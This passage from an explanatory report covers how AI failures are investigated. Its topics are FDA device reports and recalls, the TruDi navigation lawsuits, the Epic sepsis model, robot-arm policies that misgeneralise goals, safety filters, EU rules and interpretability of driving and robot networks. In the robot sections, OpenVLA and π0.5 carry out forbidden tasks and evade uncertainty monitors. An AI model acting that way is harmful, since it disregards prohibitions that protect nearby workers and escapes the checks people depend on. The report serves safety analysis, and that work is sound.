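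Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI to any injury, and that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra is right about the reports, but they rarely contain evidence that could establish such a link, so the lack of such evidence in them is not much reassurance.

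The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Investigators therefore cannot use these cases to separate the device's contribution from that of anything particular to his technique, patients or equipment.

Ralph had tried to narrow down the causes before suing. Her petition listed three possible causes: the surgeon's use of the device, a mistake by the specialist who monitored her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the navigation system. Her lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. These statements are consistent with a misplaced icon, but also with a correct display that the surgeon misread or was not watching.

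A trial judge ordered Acclarent to answer questions and produce documents. On 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's time to sue ran out, an appeals court reversed that order. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, held that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. The court ruled only on procedure, not on whether the device was safe. Ralph therefore had to allege a defect before she could seek the evidence, whereas NHTSA could demand Tesla's records without accusing the company of anything.

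### What the FDA's reports leave out

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. None gave the location of the event. About a third had no date, and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Reports also seldom record the software version.

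Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues caution against treating these as the worst devices, since their makers may simply report more diligently. The categories can mislead as well:

- The database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose meter. In one report the caller later explained that the death was unrelated, and in the other nothing suggested that the meter was involved.
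- A heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the event went down as an injury. The manufacturer's investigation blamed a human analyst rather than the software.
- Some of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips.
- A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The number of reports differs between sources. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 devices, or 5% of the devices it studied. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern flat batteries and broken cables, or AI errors that nobody recognised as such.

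In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 databases and found that most regulators do not label AI devices in them. Researchers therefore have to match reports to devices by hand. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues doubted whether some entries belonged on it.

Manufacturers carry out most of the investigations. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alarms, failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain each case fully. Only the company has the recordings needed to check its account. Babic and colleagues suggest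 an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report, but the United States has no medical counterpart of the NTSB to do this.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is firmer evidence than a report because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

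Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 AI-enabled medical devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference in the table shrinks after adjustment for other features of the devices. Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about clinical studies multiplied the recall rate by 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one.

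Hardware made a clearer difference to recall rates. Makers recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with equipment but only 2% of the standalone programs. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have nothing to do with AI, as with TruDi's suction instruments.

Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with reported problems in how people used them, though this estimate was also uncertain. Part of the link may be circular, because some of their data on problems came from notices in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, which include recalls.

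HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers found only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, which means testing whether patients do better. This is a stricter test than a performance study, which checks only whether a device gives the right answer.

### The Epic sepsis alert: a weakness no injury report would reveal

Some faults cannot be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because its estimate left a 20% chance of that. But if it reports 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong.

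Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system found a weakness of this kind in a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records. Epic's model only estimated who was likely to develop sepsis, whereas the AI Clinician recommended doses. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the Epic model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, and found that sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays.

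At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged only 183 cases in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly, where an alert could have helped most.

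Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. But changing the threshold does not improve how well the model ranks patients. Wong and colleagues measured that ranking separately and found that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without, compared with 50% by guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

A doctor whose patient died of sepsis without an alert would have had little reason to report a malfunction, since nothing had visibly broken. The Michigan researchers could find the weakness because they had the scores and outcomes of every patient, including those who came to no harm. But their study covered a single health system and measured predictions rather than injuries. Doctors also look for sepsis themselves, so the study did not establish that any patient died because there was no alert.

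The 2021 results are for an older version of the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before use. Local training addresses a likely cause of the poor results, the differences between the original patients and those at a particular hospital (distribution shift). But hospitals may then run different models under the same name, so a good result at one does not validate the alert at another.

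### Changing and monitoring a device after clearance

Most AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route often does not require tests on patients. For TruDi version 3, the FDA accepted bench tests, including a comparison with a highly accurate robot, and a simulated procedure with an average error of 1.2 millimetres.

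A later change normally needs a new clearance if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. In February 2026, for example, the FDA (2026) cleared version 8.4 of CARTO 3, a navigation system for heart procedures, together with such a plan. The applicant, Biosense Webster, also applied for the clearance of TruDi version 3.

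Plans of this kind let makers repair a weak model quickly, but they make it harder to tell from a clearance which software a hospital was running. Ong and colleagues already found it difficult to establish whether clinical evidence from an earlier version applied to the one on sale. The version covered by a clearance can be unclear even without such a plan. The FDA's recall record lists TruDi's faulty version 2.3.1 under the clearance number for version 2.

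Once a device is on the market, the FDA relies mainly on the reporting duties that apply to all devices. It can require follow-up studies of particular products, but no general rule requires manufacturers to measure how accurate their AI remains in use. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice and detect gradual deterioration.

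The FDA has also lost some of the people who would do this work. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main review units left or were laid off in early 2025, current and former employees told Reuters. The health department says the agency applies the same standards as before and is still recruiting.

### Records that could explain one injury

A hospital can learn a good deal about a single injury without understanding the network's parameters, but it needs five kinds of record, all with reliable timestamps.

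| Record | Surgical navigation | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CT scan, alignment data and sensor readings | Vital signs, test results and orders, as they reached the software |
| Output | Tip position, labelled structures and suggested route | Every score, including those too low to trigger an alert |
| Software version | Version of the program and of any learned model, with settings | Model version, local training data and alert threshold |
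| What the clinician saw | Recording of the screen and any warnings | Who received the alert, and when |
| What the clinician did | Video from the camera inside the nose | Tests and drugs ordered, or the alert dismissed |

If a carotid artery was injured, an investigator could start with a scan taken after the operation, which may show where the damage is. If the recorded tip position at the time of the injury was several millimetres from that point, the tracking or the alignment was probably wrong. If the position was right, the investigator could check whether the system had labelled the artery in the wrong place by running the same version of TruSeg on the original scan and comparing its labels with a radiologist's. If the labels were also right, the investigator would check whether a warning appeared and how the surgeon responded. More than one of these faults could be present, and correcting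 them one at a time in a replay would help show which contributed to the injury.

The tracking data would take up little space. Recording ten positions a second during a two-hour operation would produce 72,000 positions, a few megabytes at most. Video needs more storage, and hospitals would have to protect the patient's privacy and decide how long to keep the footage.

These records may not exist for the two Texas operations. The 2023 clearance summary lists patient data archiving as new in version 3 and "Not supported" in version 2. The FDA cleared version 3 on 21 July 2023, two months after the second operation. Unless the hospital or the company saved the display and tracking data another way, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the surgeon saw on the screen.

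## Factory robots: learned skills, physical limits and accident reports

Most medical AI advises a clinician, but a factory robot acts directly on whatever is within its reach. Engineers have traditionally programmed its movements in advance and fenced it off. Developers now want robots that follow written or spoken instructions and work near people, and are training neural networks to control them. After an accident with such a robot, investigators would have to find out why the network produced the movement and why nothing stopped it.

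### How a vision-language-action model moves an arm

To move a carton, a conventional program might send a robot arm to point A, close the gripper, send the arm to point B and open the gripper. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in robots that use large AI models, describes conventionally programmed robots as very precise but unable to adapt to changes around them. If someone moves the carton away from point A, the gripper still closes there but picks up nothing.

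A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In the set-up used by Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, one cycle works roughly like this:

1. A fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist supply images. The network also receives the position and speed of each joint, the state of the gripper, and an instruction to grasp a named object.
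2. A large part of the network, already trained on images and text, combines these inputs.
3. Another part produces a short series of movements. Six numbers describe each one: three for how far the hand should shift and three for how it should turn.
4. Conventional software converts the movements into motor commands.
5. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

Models differ mainly in the third step. OpenVLA, an open research model, produces the numbers one after another, much as a chatbot produces words. Two newer models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, start from random noise and refine it into a series of movements. A humanoid can use the same method, but it has more joints to move and must keep its balance.

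Programmed machines still do most of the work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. Humanoids add very few to that number, and even they may run partly on hand-written code. The humanoid maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours. These totals show that a humanoid can do one repetitive job, but not how it would respond to an unfamiliar instruction or to a person in its way.

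### Changing the scene

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of forty simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. When they moved the objects further or changed the task, the success rate fell to zero in some settings. In one example, the arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed from the scene.

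*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven things separately. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, was among the best.

| Change to the test | OpenVLA-OFT success |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Different background | 92.4% |
| Different lighting | 85.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% |
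| Camera moved | 59.7% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% |

Newer models score much higher. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% overall on the finished benchmark, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 96.2% on the tests with a different starting pose. These scores are little evidence of whether a model follows instructions, because rewording an instruction leaves the task the same, and a model that ignored the words would do just as well after the change.

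### Changing the instruction

To test this, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, and success dropped nearly to zero because the arm usually still moved the original one.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with newer models and with real robots in six scenes. The requested object was always visible and within reach. With the original instructions, all four models had succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation.

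| Test | Model | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The training data help explain this. In most of LIBERO, each scene appears with only one task, so a model can select the right action from the scene alone. This resembles the causal confusion of driving networks, because the scene is correlated with the right action but is not the reason for it.

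The models do respond to language in other ways. Ten of LIBERO's tasks share a single scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence on these tasks, success fell from at least 97% to 12% or less. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to changed directions and empty instructions, but much less to rephrasing or the names of absent objects.

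In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) suggest that an instruction calls up a familiar movement and camera input then guides how the arm carries it out. This explanation fits both results. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an especially crude case, in which the word "red" triggered a downward movement regardless of where the red object was.

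Chen and colleagues also corrected how LIBERO-PRO gives instructions to the models. In their version, π0.5 still succeeded in 9% to 47% of tests with swapped positions and 11% to 53% of tests with changed tasks, depending on the task group. These drops are large, but smaller than the complete collapse that some of the original results suggested.

### A wrong aim or a lack of skill

The robots tested by Jiang and colleagues are a good example of goal misgeneralisation because they competently found, grasped and moved the wrong object.

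Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5 did in 381 runs with altered scenes or instructions. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, did what the change required or came close in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. In nine of the 381 runs, they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift, which a robot replaying a fixed recording could not have done, but it went for whichever object now stood in the old target's place.

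A prohibition can fail in the same way. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 simulated runs (79%), about as often as it completed such tasks when told to do them. In the other 25 runs it completed no task. They call this an embodied form of goal misgeneralisation. It could also be called a gap in language skill, since none of the training instructions for these tasks contained a negation, but the result is the same for someone who relies on the prohibition. The experiment covered one model and one simulated scene.

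Other failures clearly involve a lack of skill. Emukpere and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small model, with five objects on a table. They recorded separately whether the arm grasped the named object, whether it grasped any object, and whether it ended up within 5 centimetres of the named object.

| Placement of the objects | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything | Ended near the named object |
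|---|---|---|---|
| Within small fixed areas | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Within medium-sized areas | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |

They conclude that grasping skill holds up better than instruction following. The middle row does not support this very well, because the arm nearly always reached the right place but grasped nothing in about half the runs. Their test of new combinations is better evidence. When a familiar object was in a familiar place where the model had never seen that object, the arm grasped something in 31% of runs but never the named object.

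The cause of a failure therefore depends on what changed. Failures after a new instruction in a familiar scene mostly come from pursuing the wrong goal, while those after a moved camera or an unusual starting pose often come from a lack of skill. Pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous to people nearby, because an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong container looks as though it is working properly, whereas a fumbling arm is easy to notice.

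Gong and colleagues wrote that systematic studies of misalignment in robots of this kind "remain underexplored". Their review covers 96 papers and was up to date in June 2026. Its table of representative studies lists only two works on misalignment in the model itself, one on reward hacking and one on goal misgeneralisation, and neither is about such robots. They searched mainly for work on security and privacy, so they may have missed some studies. The experiments by Chen, Jiang and Srivastava and their co-authors all came out after June.

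### Repairs through training and correction

More varied training helps when it covers the differences a robot will meet in use. Chen and colleagues trained a real arm on 400 demonstrations and tested it with objects in new positions. The arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when all the demonstrations used one layout, and in 30 when they covered four. Training on matching examples from different layouts together raised this to 35. The improvement did not extend to differences that the training data lacked. In one group of simulated tasks, every training instruction mentioned a bowl, and the retrained model still picked up the bowl when asked for something else.

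Correcting a robot during a task is also unreliable. *RoboThink* (2026) notes that a model can follow a new instruction only from familiar situations, not when it is partway through the wrong task. When Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction during a run, OpenVLA followed the new one only 35% of the time, and it did so less often when the change came later. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that models also struggle with instructions about how to do a task. A worker who sees an arm swinging too close therefore cannot count on a spoken correction and needs a stop button.

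### Two deaths involving programmed robots

In November 2023 a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man in his forties at a produce plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run when its arm gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

Many news reports said a robot had mistaken a man for a box of vegetables, but a police investigator told the Associated Press that the machine simply moved boxes onto pallets and was not an advanced AI robot. Security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. On that account, the robot had no means of telling a person from a box. These were early findings, and the police were still looking into possible technical defects and safety failings.

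A death in Alabama in June 2016 had a similar pattern. A fault stopped an assembly line at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Cusseta, and Regina Elsea, aged 20, went into a robot's enclosure with colleagues to clear the fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, found that the company had not used lockout procedures, in which workers cut a machine's power and lock the switch before they go near it. Ajin later pleaded guilty to a federal charge over the death.

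Neither investigation pointed to a learned component. In both cases a person was within reach of a machine that could still move. Locking off the power would probably have saved Elsea. The man in South Korea may have needed the power on to test the sensor, but a reduced speed or a hand-held enabling switch could have protected him. These measures would work equally well on a robot with a learned policy, because they do not depend on why the arm moves.

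### Limits on force, speed and distance

Standards for robots that share space with people turn this idea into numerical limits. Feng and colleagues describe a shift from preventing machinery faults, the focus of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, to limiting what a robot can do to a human body. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The limit for a steady force on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

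Robots too heavy or fast for such limits have to stop before they reach anyone. Suppose a robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, and stops after 0.6 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is at least 1.31 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors and an outstretched arm.

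A runtime monitor can enforce such a rule on any network. It measures distance and speed and intervenes when they become dangerous. A safety filter is a milder version that changes the network's command only as much as necessary.

### A safety filter in numbers

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

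$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. The value of $h$ may fall quickly when it is large, but it may not fall below zero.

For a hand moving straight towards a person who is standing still, let $d$ be the distance between them, $v$ the hand's speed and $a$ the strongest braking available. To keep 0.2 metres clear, the designer can choose

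$$h = d - 0.2 - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the network asks for an acceleration $u$ towards the person, then $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table uses a speed of 1 metre per second, maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared and $\alpha = 2$ per second. In every row the network outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

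| Distance to the person | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 0.75 m | +1 m/s² | Passes the command unchanged |
| 0.95 m | 0.50 m | 0 | Holds the speed steady |
| 0.70 m | 0.25 m | −1 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
| 0.45 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brakes fully and stops 0.2 m away |

The filter needs an accurate distance and working brakes, but no information about the network. If a heavy load halved the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the hand in the last row would hit the person at about 0.3 metres per second. The example also assumes that the person does not walk towards the robot, so a real filter has to include human movement, as the separation distance does.

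### When the hazard depends on meaning

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings away from dangerous positions, speeds and forces. Semantic safety depends on what things are. In one of the paper's examples, a robot asked to clean the kitchen must not mix bleach with ammonia, which would produce toxic gas.

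The filter in the table would not prevent this. The robot could pour slowly, with little force and nobody within two metres, so $h$ would stay positive. Pouring water would produce the same values. To tell the two apart, $h$ would have to depend on what is in each bottle, and that information would probably come from another trained network reading the label. If that network misread one label in fifty, the mathematical guarantee would hold only for the bottles whose labels it read correctly.

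A factory can sometimes prevent a hazard that depends on what objects are by limiting where the arm can reach, for example by storing one of the two chemicals out of its range. This works only for hazards that somebody has foreseen. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every hazard, since examples range from a blanket on a heater to peanuts served to someone with an allergy. They suggest that robots ask a person when unsure, but warn that too many requests would overwhelm the people answering. A person can also give the wrong answer, as Waymo's remote worker did in Austin.

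Monitors that look for signs of failure can miss errors the network makes with high confidence. Srivastava and Aqlan tested one that raises an alarm when the network's output is uncertain, and it flagged only 21% of the runs in which OpenVLA carried out a forbidden task. Another monitor, which compared the robot's apparent goal with its instructions, flagged all of these runs. But it also flagged all 25 runs in which the robot completed nothing, so it was no better than searching the instruction for the word "not".

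The same approach worked better when the instruction changed partway through a run. A monitor using only the camera image and the instruction caught 85% of the runs in which the robot did not follow the new instruction, close to the 88% caught by one that read the network's internal values. But most of these runs ended with the robot completing nothing, so the figures are weaker evidence about dangerous mistakes. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction. A filter that blocks the robot from entering a forbidden area would do this.

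### What European rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which it links to machine learning. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products. ISO 10218:2025, the current edition of the industrial robot standard, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

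| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, for high-risk systems | ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that changes | The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times | A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the maker set out the change in the original one | No dedicated rules for machine learning; general requirements for safety functions still apply |
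| Logging | One year for data on safety decisions made by software; five years for records of safety software versions | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | No general duty to log a learned policy's decisions |
| Incidents | The maker must tell authorities immediately if a product presents a risk | The maker must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death | No reporting system |

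The AI Act's exception for changes set out in advance resembles the American change control plans for medical devices. Lawmakers negotiating the amendment considered regulating AI in machines mainly through machinery law, so machine makers have to check the amended text to see which law imposes each duty.

The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess machine learning that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour. It is debatable whether this includes a network that developers train once and then leave unchanged. A manufacturer may avoid the question by using a vision-language-action model only to choose movements and leaving safety to a conventional filter.

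That is sensible engineering, but it affects what investigators will find after an accident. The logging rule covers the software that performs the safety function, so the log might record that the filter measured 0.7 metres and braked. It need not contain the camera images, the instruction or the movement command the network sent. The regulation also reserves these records for national authorities checking that the machine complies, so it gives an injured worker no right to see them.

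## Looking inside driving and robot networks for the cause of an action

After an accident with a factory robot, the log may contain only what the safety filter measured and did. If investigators also had the right version of the trained network and the images it received, they could replay the accident with changes to the scene and find the conditions under which the network fails. But this wouldn't show what happened inside the network. To find that out, researchers draw heat maps of the pixels that influenced an output, look for internal features they can alter, and study the written reasons that some newer networks produce before acting.

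### Heat maps and the randomisation test

The simplest heat map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change an output. If $S$ is the score a network gives a path and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map colours that pixel according to the size of $\partial S/\partial x_i$. A bright patch on a pedestrian's coat means that the coat affected the score, but the map does not show whether the network treated the coat as a person or a post.

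Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and drew the maps again. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot explain the trained network. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training.

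*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Some methods fail because they multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. A black pixel has a value of 0, so it stays at 0 on the map whatever the network computes, and a dark bird against a bright sky leaves its outline on the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a bird's outline surviving randomisation in this way, and treats the test as a minimum requirement that even a crude method should meet.

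*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did, even though *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it as insensitive to the parameters. Researchers still use the original test, for example on an image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

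In driving, Motzkus and Bernhard refined the method by drawing a separate map for each internal feature, instead of a single map that merges them. They applied it to GTRS, a research planner that scores many candidate paths, in a scene where it chose to go straight on behind another car. Three of the four most important features responded to the car ahead, and the fourth responded to yellow markings at left turns. The fourth was highly active but counted against the chosen path, because that path did not turn left.

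These maps can still mislead. A feature may stand for lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image, or it may depend on the car's speed instead. In GTRS, the image-processing layers can also add a strong false signal in the middle of the picture. The car ahead usually appears there, so a meaningless map could look like a sensible explanation.

Removing an input is a more direct way to check whether a network uses it. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from another planner, iPAD, its internal features did not change. After a crash involving a vehicle approaching from behind, that result would be more informative than a heat map.

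### Why altering a feature is stronger evidence

Motzkus and Bernhard looked for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the planner's internal numbers as a list with few active entries. In one version, at most 64 of 256 entries can be active at once. Keeping few entries active tends to give each entry a clearer meaning, which researchers work out from the scenes that activate it most.

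A feature that is active whenever a car brakes may not be causing the braking. Suppose a network computes braking as $b = 2c + 0t$, where the "car ahead" feature $c$ and the "red light" feature $t$ are each either on (1) or off (0). If the recordings contain a car ahead at every red light and nowhere else, both features are on exactly when the car brakes, so the recordings alone can't show which one causes the braking. Setting $t$ to zero while leaving $c$ alone doesn't change the braking, which proves that $t$ had no effect.

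Motzkus and Bernhard found a similar entanglement in GTRS, where a "car ahead" feature influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. This effect is real inside the network, even though a car ahead is a poor reason to infer a red light.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to lower several scores. The planner's overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. It also drove more cautiously, and its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. But they did not establish what the three features represent, so the fault remains unexplained. Inserting the autoencoder had also lowered the overall score, from 0.524 to 0.496, so the network they examined no longer behaved quite like the original.

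In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited an image to turn a green traffic light red, keeping the car's past motion and route instruction the same. The planner's path changed from driving on to stopping, and a small set of features changed sharply. They made similar edits with stop signs and pedestrians. They then directly increased the values of the features that had responded and measured the effect on braking.

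If the planner used those features to stop for a red light, raising them should have made it brake. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Most of the process that leads the planner to brake for a red light therefore remains unexplained. The planner never controlled a car, so the experiment cannot show how changing a feature would affect a whole drive.

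### Altering the networks that move robot arms

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, altered individual neurons in robot policies. Certain layers of these networks compute a weighted sum,

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers belonging to neuron $i$, and $a_i(x)$ is how strongly that neuron responds to the current input $x$. The researchers compared each $w_i$ with the network's vocabulary and grouped neurons that favoured words related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high". They then held $a_i$ at a fixed value for one group, whatever the cameras showed.

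In one test, a real arm put a toy penguin in a basket, and raising the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten runs. In a second test, raising the "slow" neurons gave the smallest planned movements, although the arm carried out only the unaltered commands. Raising random neurons changed little, so the effect came from the choice of neurons. Raising the "high" and "fast" neurons also changed little. The researchers suggest that the policy may already have represented its normal movement as high and fast, but they did not test this. They also warn that a group chosen for "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which an accident investigator would need to tell apart.

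Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced much more of the computation. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task, then copied it into the part of the network that generates movements while the network attempted another. On a real arm, the two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks.

| What the researchers copied in | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
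|---|---|---|
| Activity recorded during the other task | 26 of 26 runs | 18 of 26 runs |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activity of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Next they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there. The copied activity therefore specified a location rather than the toy itself, which helps explain why small shifts in a scene can make such robots fail. The effect varies between models. In simulation, the copied activity determined the robot's action 99.6% of the time in π0.5 but only 52.1% in SmolVLA.

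The same study shows that reading a network without altering it can mislead. In each model that takes instructions, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did so anyway in 29 of 30 runs. An investigator who found the prohibition inside the network might wrongly conclude that the robot had acted on it.

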